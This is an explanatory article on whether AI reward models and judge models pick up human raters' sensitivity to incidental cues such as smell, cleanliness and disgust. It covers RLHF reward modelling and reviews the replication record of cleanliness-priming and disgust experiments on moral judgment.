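# Should AI judges share human moral sensitivity to incidental cues such as colour, cleanliness and disgust?

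## What an incidental cue is and how AI judges are trained

An AI judge is a model that scores or compares answers, images or actions. Developers use AI judges to grade and train other models. They use human ratings to train or check many of these judges, and some psychology experiments suggest that people's surroundings and mood change how harshly they judge wrongdoing. This raises the questions of whether AI judges pick up the same sensitivity and whether they should.

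A rater who reads a moral dilemma in a room that smells of fish might give the act 6 out of 7 for wrongness, when the same rater would have given it 5 in clean air. The rater can notice the smell and allow for it, but a model that later learns from the score receives only the text of the dilemma and the number 6. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scents of right and wrong*, tested how smell affects human raters. They had 36 undergraduates rate acts such as stepping on a kitten's tail, with an open bottle of fish essence, strawberry essence or plain water about 30 centimetres away. The students judged harmful acts more harshly beside the fish than beside the strawberry, but there was no reliable difference between the fish and the water.

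### Incidental cues

The smell is an incidental cue, meaning something present during a judgment that has no bearing on whether the act is right or wrong. Cue sensitivity is how much a verdict changes when an incidental cue changes and every morally relevant fact stays the same. In the example, it is one point out of seven.

Whether a cue is incidental depends on the question. Dirt on the rater's desk is irrelevant to whether a cashier stole from the till, but dirt in a restaurant kitchen is evidence when someone complains about the kitchen. Experimenters therefore have to use judgment in screening their cues. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) placed short emotional stories before moral questions and tested whether language models changed their answers. They excluded stories about events such as a death in the family, which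 could plausibly excuse someone from ordinary duties, and stories with a moral lesson. They kept a description of a foul smell. For one set of dilemmas, they also put the word "Later" between the story and the dilemma to separate them further.

The clearest way to measure cue sensitivity is to compare a judge's ratings of a counterfactual pair, two versions of one item that differ, as nearly as possible, in a single cue. Suppose a judge rates four such pairs and the cue changes its ratings by +2, −2, +1 and −1. The signed shift, which keeps the direction of each change, averages zero, while the absolute shift, which ignores direction, averages 1.5. A cue can therefore change a judge's ratings without raising or lowering them on average. However, the absolute shift can overstate the cue's effect, because random variation in the ratings also adds to it and does not cancel out in the average.

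### How a reward model learns from raters

Developers usually use human ratings to train language models through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) divides the process into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. Next, they collect human preferences between answers and use them to train a reward model, which scores each response. Then the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model.

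To collect preferences, developers show a rater a prompt with two answers and ask which is better. Some projects ask for rankings instead. For InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI, raters ranked four to nine answers to a prompt, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. Other projects ask how much better the preferred answer is, but developers usually keep only which answer won. According to Lambert, professional workforces produce this data for the most popular models. Vendors deliver it in weekly batches, and a typical contract might run for six weeks.

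To build the reward model, engineers usually add a small output layer to a language model, so that it returns one number for a prompt and answer. The Bradley-Terry model then turns the difference between two such numbers into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(score A − score B), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of one point gives 0.73, and a lead of three gives 0.95. For each pair a rater has labelled, the computer calculates the probability that the current scores give to the rater's choice. The penalty is the negative logarithm of that probability, which is 0.31 if the chosen answer leads by one point and 1.31 if it trails by one. Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce the average penalty over tens or hundreds of thousands of pairs.

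This formula depends only on the difference between the two scores. Scores of 5 and 4 predict the same choice as scores of 105 and 104, so a smell that lowered a rater's opinion of both answers equally would not change the label. A cue affects the label only if it favours one answer over the other. The formula also has no term for the rater's reasons, so any feature that regularly distinguishes chosen answers from rejected ones can raise a score, even if no rater would defend it.

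A judge model, by contrast, is a language model that developers prompt, or sometimes specially train, to rate or compare things, and it can do so without new human labels. Lambert reproduces a well-known prompt from the chat evaluation MT-Bench. It contains the user's question, two answers, and instructions to compare them briefly and give a verdict of A, B or tie. It also includes instructions to disregard the order of the answers, their length and the names of the assistants. The prompt's writers were worried about these incidental cues, but nothing enforces the instructions if the model doesn't follow them.

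*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes reward models, which take a question and one answer and return a number, from evaluators, which take a question and two answers and return a choice. Small effects can shift a number without changing a choice, so tests that record only an evaluator's choice can miss them. Shaw and colleagues instead measured the probability that a model assigned to each possible verdict, which reveals shifts too small to change the verdict. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) describes a less clear-cut case, generative reward models, which write a critique of a response and then derive a score from it.

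### Where a cue can sit

An incidental cue can appear in the rater's surroundings, in the item being judged, or in the text a model learned language from before it was trained on preference labels.

Developers don't show the model the room where a rater works, so a fishy smell there can affect the model only through the rater's choices. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, call a preference label "a situated record of comparative judgment" and rewrite the Bradley-Terry formula so that each score depends on the rater's state at the time. The reward model then learns an average over the raters' states. The paper concerns prolonged stress and distressing work, not smells. It offers a hypothesis and an audit plan, but doesn't show that the effect exists. The effect would be difficult to check from outside because the available datasets hold prompts,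 answers and choices, often with a time stamp, but seldom record workload, breaks or what the rater had been reading an hour earlier.

Cues in the item reach the model directly. An answer about the benefits of exercise can be written as a sentence or as a numbered list with the same content, and both the rater and the model receive the list. To isolate such features, Bharadwaj and colleagues had a language model rewrite an answer to exaggerate one feature, then rewrite that version to remove it. They compared the two rewrites with each other rather than with the original, so that any side effects of rewriting would affect both versions. The stories that Shaw and colleagues put before their dilemmas are also cues in the item, since a model given a story about a foul smell is responding to the words that describe it.

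That leaves pretraining, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of mostly human-written text. Engineers build reward models from pretrained models, so reward models keep some of what was learned from that text. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) compared reward models built on Meta's Llama with ones built on Google's Gemma. When scoring one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, a Gemma-based model gave its top scores to variants of "Love", while a Llama-based model from the same developer, trained on the same preference data, gave its top scores to variants of "Freedom".

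They then trained their own pairs of reward models with identical data and settings. In one run with about 77,000 preferences, the gap between Llama and Gemma narrowed early, then stopped closing about a third of the way through. Removing most of that gap seemed to require around 100,000 preferences or more, and a third family, Qwen, still differed from both after 100,000. These experiments did not test incidental cues, though Gemma-based models did rank words about sanctity or purity higher than Llama-based ones. They did so whether the prompt asked for the best thing or the worst, so the result is hard to interpret as a value. The experiments do show that two reward models can differ for reasons that have nothing to do with their raters.

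### Why psychologists expected such effects

Much of the human evidence comes from priming, which means exposing someone to a stimulus to influence a later, unrelated judgment. Three ideas made it plausible that priming would affect moral verdicts.

One explanation is that people use their feelings as information. Li and colleagues write that people sometimes mistake their current emotion for a reaction to what they are evaluating, especially when they have not noticed where the emotion came from. In *Disgust as embodied moral judgment* (2008), Simone Schnall and colleagues induced disgust with a bad smell, a disgusting room, a memory and a video, and reported that it could make moral judgments harsher. The theory also predicts that disgust will have less effect when its source is obvious. In a pilot for that work, participants plunged an arm into something gooey and their moral judgments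 did not change. The experimenters suggested that the disgust had been too easy to trace. They may be right, but this kind of explanation makes the theory compatible with either result. Van Dijke, van Houwelingen and colleagues built on the same theory in *So Gross and Yet so Far Away*, but called the evidence on disgust and moral judgment inconclusive.

In 2001 the psychologist Jonathan Haidt proposed the social intuitionist model, which holds that a moral verdict usually begins as a quick intuition and that reasoning follows to justify it. The older tradition of Lawrence Kohlberg had put deliberate reasoning first. If intuition comes first, an unrelated gut feeling should be able to sway the verdict. Wheatley and Haidt (2005) tested this by hypnotising people to feel disgust at an ordinary word, "take" or "often". Participants rated the same misdeeds as more immoral when the description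 contained their trigger word. *Moral judgment as information processing*, a review, points out that most attempts to manipulate intuitions have relied on disgust, and that people find disgust unusually hard to justify in words, so the research may overstate how far intuition governs moral judgment in general.

People speak of dirty hands and dirty mouths, and some psychologists think these metaphors reflect a real link in the mind between physical and moral purity. *The Bitter Truth about Morality* recounts an experiment in which participants lied by voicemail or email and then rated consumer products. Those who lied by voicemail more strongly preferred mouthwash, while those who lied by email more strongly preferred hand sanitiser.

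These ideas have different consequences for a machine. If raters do mistake their own nausea for moral disapproval, a reward model can't feel that nausea and is affected only through the labels they give. But the purity metaphor appears in written text, so a model could learn it in pretraining even if no rater was ever exposed to a bad smell.

### How to read the experiments

Studies of this kind report an effect size called d: the difference between two group averages, divided by the standard deviation of the scores. If one group averages 52 on a 100-point wrongness scale, another averages 50, and the standard deviation is 20, then d is 0.1. Landy and Goodwin (2015), in *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?*, pooled 50 experiments and found an average d of 0.11, or about two points on that scale. The choice of comparison can matter as much as the cue. For harmful acts, Li and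 colleagues report a d of 0.41 between fish and strawberry but only 0.12 between fish and water. (The same students sat through all three conditions, and the arithmetic shows that the divisor there is the spread of each person's change.)

Statistical power is the chance that a study will detect a real effect of a given size. The studies that Landy and Goodwin gathered averaged 100 participants. At the usual significance threshold, an experiment that splits 100 people into two equal groups would detect a d of 0.11 roughly one time in twelve. A power of 80 per cent would take about 1,300 people in each group.

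A direct replication repeats an earlier study's method as closely as possible. Its failure to find the original effect is more informative when it has high power, meaning a high chance of detecting an effect of a given size if one exists. One direct replication of a hand-washing experiment found no difference. Its power was 0.99, so it had only a 1% chance of missing an effect of the size it was looking for, but it could still have missed a much smaller one.

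Publication bias arises when journals publish positive results and null results go unpublished. In Landy and Goodwin's collection, the published studies had an average effect size of d = 0.17, and the unpublished ones 0.03. A statistical correction that fills in the studies presumed missing brought the estimate to −0.01.

A ceiling effect occurs when answers bunch at the end of a scale and leave little room for a difference to show. Li and colleagues also tested young children. With the water bottle on the table, the four-year-olds gave harmful acts an average of 3.32 on a scale that stops at 4, so a smell could have raised the average by at most 0.68.

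## Cleanliness: the word-puzzle and hand-washing experiments

A heated dispute in 2014 over whether thinking of cleanliness makes people more lenient centred on a ceiling effect. Schnall, Benton and Harvey (2008) had originally made the claim in *With a Clean Conscience*, based on two experiments with students at the University of Plymouth. They reasoned that if disgust makes moral judgments harsher, a sense of purity should make them milder.

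### The original experiments

The first experiment began with a word puzzle. Forty students each received 40 sets of four words and underlined three words in each set that made a sentence. For half of the students, 20 of the sets contained words such as "pure", "washed" or "immaculate". The other students saw only neutral words. Everyone then rated how wrong six acts were, from 0 (perfectly OK) to 9 (extremely wrong):

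- eating one's own dog after it has died
- diverting a runaway trolley so that it kills one workman instead of five
- keeping the money from a lost wallet
- killing a terminally ill survivor of a plane crash to avoid starving
- putting false information on a résumé
- using a kitten for sexual arousal

The students who had seen cleanliness words gave an average rating of 4.98, compared with 5.81 for the others (d = −0.60, where the minus sign means more lenient). The cleanliness group was more lenient on all six acts, but the difference was significant only for the act involving the kitten (6.70 against 8.25).

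The experiment had only 40 students, so its evidence was weak. The 95 per cent confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, ran from −1.23 to 0.04. The p-value, the chance of a difference at least this large if the words had no effect, was 0.064, just over the usual threshold of 0.05. With 20 people per group, a difference must reach a d of about 0.64 to pass that threshold, so a small effect can be significant only if the experiment overestimates it.

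In the second experiment, 44 students watched a disgusting three-minute clip from the film *Trainspotting* and then moved to another room. The experimenter told half of them that it was a staff room that had to stay clean and tidy, and that they must wash their hands on the way in. One student refused, and the remaining 43 rated the same six acts as before, but on a scale from 1 to 7. The mean rating across the six acts was about 4.7 for those who washed and 5.4 for those who didn't (d = −0.85, interval −1.47 to −0.22). This time the difference was significant for the trolley and the wallet but not for the kitten.

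This result was statistically stronger, but the design makes it hard to interpret. Only the hand-washers heard the room described as clean and tidy, and Schnall and colleagues accepted that those words might have acted as a prime. They also presumed that washing had reduced the students' disgust, without measuring it again afterwards. Every student saw the disgusting clip, so the experiment could not show that the clip had made anyone harsher. If the clip had the average effect that Landy and Goodwin found for incidental disgust (d = 0.11), removing that effect completely should have changed the ratings by about the same amount, but the reported effect was nearly eight times as large.

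### The Michigan replications

Johnson, Cheung and Donnellan (2014), in *Does Cleanliness Influence Moral Judgments?*, repeated both experiments at Michigan State University. Schnall supplied the materials, and they registered their plans before collecting data. They chose samples large enough to give at least 0.99 power to detect effects as large as the original ones.

The word-puzzle experiment had 208 students after exclusions. The cleanliness group averaged 6.45 and the neutral group 6.48, an effect size (d) of −0.01 with an interval from −0.28 to 0.26. The earlier kitten result did not reappear. In the hand-washing experiment, with 126 students, both groups averaged 5.65, and the interval for d ran from −0.34 to 0.36.

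The replication changed one detail of the second procedure. The Michigan staff room had no sink, so students washed their hands just outside it. Johnson and colleagues thought this was unlikely to matter because both original groups had sat in a room with a sink and still differed. If seeing a sink primes cleanliness, removing it from the room should have increased the difference between washers and non-washers.

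Replication Index's *Dr. Schnall's R-Index* (2014), a post on a blog about the reliability of psychology, calculated that the Michigan word-puzzle study had a 31 per cent chance of detecting a d of 0.2. The replicators themselves concluded that the true effects were probably much smaller than the original estimates, and that future studies should be large enough to detect a d of 0.10 or less.

Null results were common in the special journal issue that carried their paper. Marsman, Schönbrodt and colleagues (2017), in *A Bayesian bird's eye view of 'Replications of important results'*, reanalysed the issue's replications by testing whether each result was more probable if the effect was real or if it was zero. In 51 of 60 tests, the evidence favoured no effect at least slightly. They warned against extending this to all of social psychology, because researchers may have chosen to replicate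 findings they already doubted.

### Did a ceiling hide the effect?

Schnall, in *Clean Data* (2014), objected that the Michigan students had judged too harshly for the test to work. In the neutral group of the word-puzzle experiment, 38 per cent of the answers were at the top of the scale, compared with 28 per cent in Plymouth. In the hand-washing experiment, the figures were 44 and 28 per cent. She argued that these students might have given higher ratings if the scale had gone further, and that the null results therefore showed nothing about whether her findings were reproducible.

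She also found that acts with more top ratings in her original data tended to show a smaller effect of cleanliness, although with only 12 data points the correlation of −0.49 was not significant. The Michigan data showed no such pattern, which she attributed to almost every act being rated near the top of the scale.

A ceiling on the rating scale can shrink a real effect. Say cleanliness words lowered everyone's private rating of an act by 0.83 points, the difference in the original experiment. A student whose private rating was 11 would still answer 9, the top of the scale, but a student at 7 would give a lower answer. About 39 per cent of all answers in the Michigan word-puzzle study were at the top, so by a rough calculation the average should still have fallen by about 0.5 points. With 208 students, the study had about a 90 per cent chance of detecting a drop that large, but the actual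 drop was 0.03 points.

Reanalyses by others reached a similar conclusion with better methods. Simkovic (2014), in *Guess what?! Another Analysis of the Schnall-Johnson Data*, used a model that treats each rating as a step on an underlying scale with no upper limit. On that scale, the original word-puzzle effect was 0.67, and the Michigan estimate was −0.02, with an interval from −0.22 to 0.19. In simulations, the ceiling would have roughly halved the measured effect, but not removed it, even if the students had rated only the kitten, the act with the most extreme answers.

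Simonsohn (2014), in *Ceiling Effects and Replications*, looked at the whole distribution of answers. In the original hand-washing experiment, the two groups differed most between 4 and 6 on the seven-point scale. About 60 per cent of the Michigan data fell in that range, below the top of the scale, and the groups still didn't differ. He also fitted a Tobit model, which allows for the possibility that people who gave the top answer would have gone higher if the scale had let them. The estimated Michigan effects were less than a twentieth of the original ones.

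Simonsohn also found a problem with Schnall's correlation. She had measured each effect as the difference between the two group averages, divided by their sum. By that measure, a one-point drop from 3 to 2 counts as 0.20 and one from 9 to 8 as 0.06, so harshly rated acts show smaller effects even without a ceiling effect. When he used plain differences, the correlation disappeared.

In their rejoinder, *Hunting for Artifacts*, the replicators removed every top answer and still found no effect, but Simonsohn pointed out that discarding so much data can greatly reduce a study's power, so this proves little. Their better argument was that women gave harsher ratings than men in both Michigan experiments, with d values of 0.41 and 0.69, so the scale had enough room to register a moderate difference between groups. They also noted that 70 per cent of the neutral group in Plymouth had given the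 kitten the top rating, compared with 56 per cent in Michigan. If a ceiling rules out finding an effect, it should have ruled out the kitten result in Plymouth, which was the original word-puzzle experiment's only significant result for a single act. Yarkoni argued both points in *There is no ceiling effect in Johnson, Cheung, & Donnellan (2014)*.

Schnall replied to Simonsohn that the Tobit model rests on assumptions, and that a null result remains inconclusive when so many scores are extreme. But the trolley dilemma doesn't require such a model, because only three of the 126 students in the Michigan hand-washing experiment gave it the highest rating. The original experiment found a d of −0.78 for that dilemma, and the replication found 0.08. A ceiling effect seems unlikely to explain this difference.

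Schnall had also suggested that students in the American Midwest might be more conservative and therefore judge more harshly. The replicators tested this with another 736 Michigan State students, who did the word puzzle online. Conservative students did give slightly harsher ratings, but political views made no detectable difference to the effect of the cleanliness words, which was d = −0.05 overall. Schnall did not accept this as a direct replication, because nobody can check whether people at home are concentrating on the puzzle.

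A smaller online study is useful here because its participants were no harsher than the original ones. Babies Learning Language's *Another replication of Schnall, Benton, & Harvey (2008)* (2014) describes how Fiona Lee, a student on a research methods course, gave the word puzzle to 90 adults. She found no effect of the cleanliness words. In her neutral group, about 27 per cent of answers were at the top of the scale, almost exactly the Plymouth figure. An exploratory analysis found only weak evidence of an effect among the youngest participants.

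### Do the words work only on people who hurry?

Some defenders of the original finding moved on to explaining the Michigan null result by the effort participants put into the puzzle. *Confounds in "Failed" Replications* (2019) maintained that a ceiling effect could be responsible, but suggested that effort was probably more important. That idea came from Huang (2014), also titled *Does cleanliness influence moral judgments?*, which proposed that primes work when people barely notice them. Someone who rushes through the puzzle might absorb the idea of cleanliness without thinking about it, but might become aware of it if they worked carefully.

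Huang first looked for this pattern in the Michigan data. Among the 57 students who had solved 38 or fewer of the 40 puzzles, d was −0.41, though the interval included zero. Huang acknowledges in the supplement that this was one of several ways to define low effort, and the one that came closest to supporting the hypothesis. The result could suggest an idea to test, but it was not evidence for that idea.

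The first new study recruited 214 online workers and found no significant overall effect (d = −0.17). The effect was barely significant among the faster half (d = −0.41). However, the claim that effort matters depends on the difference between the faster and slower halves, which was not significant.

Huang then randomly assigned 440 online workers to hurried or careful instructions. The hurried group read that they should go as fast as possible and not worry about mistakes. The careful group read that they should do their best and that the researchers would screen the data for errors. Cleanliness words made the hurried group more lenient (d = −0.29) and the careful group slightly harsher (d = 0.19, not significant). A repeat with 436 people found effects of −0.37 in the hurried group and 0.17 in the careful group. In both studies, the instructions significantly changed the effect of the words.

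This is the best evidence for any cleanliness effect on moral judgment, because the second study repeated a prediction with the same exclusion rules. In both studies, however, people told to hurry took as long over the survey as people told to be careful. Huang suggested that time is a crude measure, since a slow participant may be distracted. That is plausible, but the studies then have no direct check that the instructions changed anyone's effort.

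If Huang were right, the effect would be easy to miss in a set of human ratings. Hurried raters would move one way and careful raters might move the other, so the net shift could be close to zero even though the cue was changing individual verdicts. But the pattern has not replicated well. FORRT's online atlas of replication studies lists two attempts from 2018 to replicate Huang's paper and records both as failures. One, by Poulter and colleagues, had a p-value of 0.667. The other, *Response Effort on Cleanliness Priming for Moral Judgements* by Jackson and colleagues, concluded that it was an informative failure.

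### The wider record

Counting successes and failures gives a misleading picture of the original finding. FORRT lists seven replications, of which three succeeded, three failed and one was mixed. One of the successes is Huang's paper, which found no overall effect. One of the failures comes from Boyce, Mathur and Frank (2023), *Eleven years of student replication projects*, a collection of 176 student replications, and is probably Lee's study counted a second time. The mixed entry is *Influence of Cleanliness on Moral Judgements* (2018), by Chaves and colleagues, whose result was not significantly different from either zero or the original effect.

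That leaves two successes, by Besman and colleagues (2013) and Arbesfeld and colleagues (2014). Both were student projects from one teacher's research methods course, with 60 people each. They found d values of about −0.46 and −0.48, neither significant on an ordinary two-sided test. In a comment under its post, Replication Index called the two results too similar to be credible, with odds of less than one in a quadrillion. That calculation is wrong, because two independent studies would produce results this close about one time in fifty. The similarity is a little odd but doesn't justify dismissing the studies, though their small size is a good reason to give them little weight.

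The larger studies are more informative. Minus signs again mean that people were more lenient after the cleanliness cue.

| Experiment | People | d | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schnall and colleagues, word puzzle | 40 | −0.60 | −1.23 to 0.04 |
| Schnall and colleagues, hand-washing | 43 | −0.85 | −1.47 to −0.22 |
| Johnson and colleagues, word puzzle | 208 | −0.01 | −0.28 to 0.26 |
| Johnson and colleagues, hand-washing | 126 | 0.01 | −0.34 to 0.36 |
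| Johnson and colleagues, word puzzle online | 736 | −0.05 | −0.19 to 0.10 |
| Huang, first study | 214 | −0.17 | −0.43 to 0.10 |
| Huang, second study | 440 | −0.04 | −0.23 to 0.15 |
| Huang, repeat of second study | 436 | −0.08 | −0.27 to 0.10 |

The five word-puzzle replications in the table, with 2,034 people in total, have a size-weighted average d of about −0.06, with an interval from roughly −0.15 to 0.02. The data are compatible with no effect or a very small one in the direction Schnall and colleagues predicted, but not with anything near −0.60. At −0.06, cleanliness words would lower a rating by less than a tenth of a point on the ten-point scale, and an experiment would need about 4,400 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect that small. A reward model trained on such raters would have very little cleanliness sensitivity to learn.

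*Grounded procedures* (Lee and Schwarz, 2021) proposes a broader theory of physical cleansing, in which cleaning oneself separates a person from earlier experiences, good or bad. In a commentary on the paper, Otterbring, Mitkidis and colleagues (2020) summarise the theory as predicting that washing should weaken the influence of whatever came before, and that manipulations which involve the body more should have stronger effects. Washing one's hands after a disgusting film should therefore weaken the film's influence more than reading the word "immaculate" would.

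Lee and Schwarz considered the evidence for cleansing effects robust. Ross, van Aert and colleagues (2021) disagreed in *The role of meta-analysis and preregistration in assessing the evidence*, pointing to publication bias and to researchers' freedom to choose among analyses. Several replications, including one by Earp and colleagues (2014), had already failed to reproduce a related finding that people who recall their own misdeeds want to clean themselves.

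Researchers have tested the hand-washing result much less than the word-puzzle result, and the Michigan experiment does not rule out an effect of d = 0.2.

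## Disgust: bitter drinks, bad smells and harsher verdicts

The cleanliness experiments grew out of an earlier claim that disgust makes people judge wrongdoing more harshly, even when something unrelated causes the disgust. Psychologists have tested this with hypnosis, foul smells, dirty desks, film clips and bitter drinks. The early experiments had few participants and reported some large effects. In later work with many more people, the average effect was close to zero.

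### Hypnosis, smells and dirty desks

Wheatley and Haidt (2005), in *Hypnotic Disgust Makes Moral Judgments More Severe*, wanted to change what people felt without changing any fact about the act they were judging. They hypnotised 64 people who were easy to hypnotise and told them to feel "a brief pang of disgust" at a trigger word, either "take" or "often", and to forget the instruction. Everyone then rated the misdeeds in six stories by marking a line, and the researchers converted the marks to scores from 0 to 100. Each story had two versions with the same meaning, so a corrupt congressman either "will take bribes" or "is often bribed". Each person's trigger word appeared in three of the stories.

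The analysis covered the 45 people who had forgotten the instruction. Their average wrongness rating was 73.9 for stories with the trigger word and 64.7 for stories without it. The hypnosis seems to have worked. When assistants later invited people to "take a cookie", those whose trigger word was "take" took about half as many as the others.

A second experiment, with 63 people in the analysis, found a smaller difference (73.4 against 69.6), which was significant on one of two statistical tests. It also included a story about Dan, a student council representative who picks discussion topics that appeal to both professors and students. Dan does nothing wrong, but his average wrongness rating was 2.7 without the trigger word and 14 with it. Some people searched for a justification, and one wrote, "It just seems like he's up to something."

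Several philosophers took Dan's story as evidence that disgust alone can make people condemn an innocent act. May (2014), in *Does Disgust Influence Moral Judgment?*, replied that a rating of 14 out of 100 is still close to "not at all morally wrong". An earlier draft of the hypnosis paper mentioned only two people who rated Dan above 65. May also noted that the trigger word made a significant difference to only two of the six stories in the first experiment and one of the seven in the second. The largest difference in the first experiment was for a sexual relationship between second cousins (67.6 against 43.3), while the rating for a man who ate his dead dog hardly changed. These results don't refute the finding, because experiments this small can easily miss real differences in single stories, but a few stories could account for most of the average difference.

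The four experiments in *Disgust as embodied moral judgment* used more ordinary sources of disgust: a novelty "fart spray", a sticky desk, a disgusting memory and the toilet scene from *Trainspotting*. The smell made people's moral judgments harsher in general. In the other three experiments, disgust had this effect only on people who scored high on a questionnaire about noticing bodily sensations, such as a dry mouth.

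### The bitter-drink experiment and its replication

The most striking result came from Eskine, Kacinik and Prinz (2011), in *A Bad Taste in the Mouth*. They told 57 people that the study was about how arm movements affect thinking, to explain why it involved drinking something during a moral judgment task. The drink was Swedish Bitters (a herbal digestive aid), a sweet berry punch or water. Participants rated the six stories from the first hypnosis experiment: the cousins, the dog, the congressman, a shoplifter, a lawyer looking for clients in a hospital emergency room, and a student stealing library books. The researchers averaged each person's six ratings and removed three people who had guessed the hypothesis, which left 15 in the bitter group, 18 in the sweet group and 21 in the water group.

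The bitter group judged more harshly than the water group (d = 1.09) and the sweet group (d = 1.22). If the scores follow a bell curve, a d of 1.09 means the average person in the bitter group was harsher than about 86 per cent of the water group. Among the 19 political conservatives, the bitter drink had an effect of 2.21 compared with the other two drinks. Among the 25 liberals, the effect was 0.74 and not significant, but the paper did not report a test of whether the effect differed between conservatives and liberals.

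In *Reexamining the effect of gustatory disgust on moral judgment*, Ghelfi, Christopherson and colleagues (2020) combined 11 direct replications from eight universities in the United States and Europe, with 1,137 participants. Each laboratory registered its plans in advance and submitted a video of a practice session so that reviewers could check the procedure. As intended, participants found the bitter drink more disgusting than the others, rating it 5.8 on average on a seven-point scale, compared with 2.0 for the punch and 1.4 for the water.

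The average moral ratings hardly differed, at 70.7 in the bitter group, 68.9 in the water group and 71.3 in the sweet group. The pooled effect, measured as Hedges' g (almost the same as d in samples of this size), was 0.10 for bitter against water (95 per cent interval −0.06 to 0.26) and −0.05 for bitter against sweet (−0.19 to 0.09). Conservatives did not show the pattern either, although only 142 were in laboratories with enough conservatives to compare.

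The sweet drink matters because the theory predicts that the bitter group will be harsher than both the sweet and water groups. Ghelfi and colleagues also reported, from a regression, that the bitter group was significantly harsher than the water group. However, because of how they coded the three drinks, this coefficient actually compares water with the average of the two flavoured drinks. It suggests that flavoured drinks might make people slightly harsher, but it doesn't support an effect of disgust in particular.

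The replication's six ratings were only weakly correlated, so their average was a noisy measure. This is a weakness because noise makes a standardised effect look smaller. But the original experiment used the same six stories, so noise is unlikely to explain why it found an effect about ten times as large.

### What fifty experiments add up to

Across 31 published and 19 unpublished experiments, Landy and Goodwin found an average effect of d = 0.11, with an interval from 0.04 to 0.19. The interval excludes zero, so the effect was statistically reliable, but it was tiny, accounting for about 0.3 per cent of the variation in people's moral judgments.

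They then checked for publication bias. Small experiments give less precise results than large ones, so in a complete collection their results should scatter widely but evenly on both sides of the average. The small published experiments leaned towards large positive effects. A correction called trim-and-fill estimates how many results are missing from the other side, adds mirror images of the extreme ones, and recalculates the average. It added ten imaginary studies to the 31 published ones, which brought the estimate down to −0.01, with an interval from −0.12 to 0.10. The correction therefore started from the published average of 0.17, although people often quote 0.11 and −0.01 as the estimates before and after it.

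Trim-and-fill is a rough method, because small experiments could find larger effects for reasons other than publication bias, such as using stronger smells. The unpublished experiments, which the reviewers collected by writing to researchers and mailing lists, are better evidence that the true effect is close to zero. Their average effect was 0.03, a figure that doesn't depend on guessing which results are missing.

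Landy and Goodwin call 0.11 an upper bound because most of the experiments may have provoked moral disapproval along with disgust. In the *Trainspotting* scene, a drug addict digs through a filthy public toilet to find his drugs, and viewers may disapprove of him as well as feel disgusted. Someone sitting at a greasy desk may be annoyed with the experimenter who put them there. If that disapproval carries over to the next task, the experiment will overstate the effect of disgust itself. Photographs of rotting animals show nobody misbehaving, but participants may still resent the experimenter for showing them.

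General discomfort might also make judgments harsher. Olatunji, Puncochar and Cox (2016), in *Effects of Experienced Disgust on Morally-Relevant Judgments*, had people judge offences while holding a hand in imitation vomit, ice water or room-temperature water. Those with a hand in ice water gave the harshest judgments. An experiment that compares disgust only with a neutral condition can't show whether disgust or general discomfort made people harsher.

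These problems would all inflate the estimate, but others could shrink it. An experiment that fails to disgust anyone will show no effect even if disgust matters. This probably isn't the main explanation for the low average, because in the vast majority of the experiments, researchers had checked that their method caused disgust.

### How many people a test would need

A standard approximation gives the sample size for comparing two groups:

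people in each group = 2 × ((1.96 + 0.84) / d)²

The 1.96 comes from the usual significance threshold, which requires a difference to be at least 1.96 times its standard error. The 0.84 is the extra margin that puts 80 per cent of results above that threshold. With d = 0.11, the formula gives 2 × (2.8 / 0.11)², or about 1,296 people per group, the source of the earlier figure of 1,300. Because d is squared, halving the effect quadruples the number of people needed.

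The early experiments were far smaller. Landy and Goodwin calculated the effects below for each experiment as a whole, ignoring subgroups such as people who notice their bodily sensations. A positive number means that disgusted people were harsher.

| Experiment | Source of disgust | People | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheatley and Haidt, first | hypnosis | 45 | 0.53 |
| Wheatley and Haidt, second | hypnosis | 63 | 0.25 |
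| *Disgust as embodied moral judgment*, first | bad smell | 120 | 0.75 |
| Same paper, second | dirty desk | 43 | 0.13 |
| Same paper, third | memory | 69 | 0.04 |
| Same paper, fourth | film clip | 133 | 0.27 |
| Same paper, pilot | gooey substance | 43 | −0.12 |
| Eskine and colleagues | bitter drink | 54 | 1.16 |

The hypnosis experiments compared each person's ratings with and without the trigger word, so they needed fewer people than the formula gives. The other six experiments had 462 people in total, less than a fifth of the number needed for one adequate test of d = 0.11.

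If the true effect of a bitter drink were 0.11, the original experiment would have had about a 6 per cent chance of finding a significant difference between bitter and water, barely more than the 5 per cent chance if the drink did nothing. With groups of 15 and 21, a difference has to reach about 0.7 to be significant, so any significant result would have overstated the true effect at least sixfold.

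The replication was also too small to reliably detect an effect of 0.11. With 381 people in the bitter group and 371 in the water group, its chance of doing so was about one in three. It rules out anything like the original result, but it can't distinguish a very small effect from none.

### Does the average hide a stronger effect?

Schnall, Haidt, Clore and Jordan replied to the meta-analysis in 2015 with *Landy and Goodwin confirmed most of our findings then drew the wrong conclusions*. According to Ghelfi and colleagues, the reply proposed that taste is an especially powerful source of disgust, and that disgust has more influence on people who are unaware of its link to their judgments and on people who are sensitive to their bodily sensations. If this is right, averaging all the experiments could hide a real effect. Landy and Goodwin answered that their conclusions had been "tentative,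 but appropriate".

Their own results gave some support to the claim about taste. Experiments that used taste or smell had an average effect of 0.37, compared with 0.13 for visual methods, 0.04 for imagined or remembered disgust and 0.01 for everything else. But the 0.37 average comes from eight results, and their tables suggest that these came from only four experiments with 286 people in total. Without one of the four, the original bitter-drink experiment, the results average about 0.22 when weighted by sample size. The later replication had about four times as many people as all four combined, and found an effect of 0.10 compared with water. For smell, the newest evidence is the small experiment by Li and colleagues, where the difference between fish essence and water was also close to 0.1.

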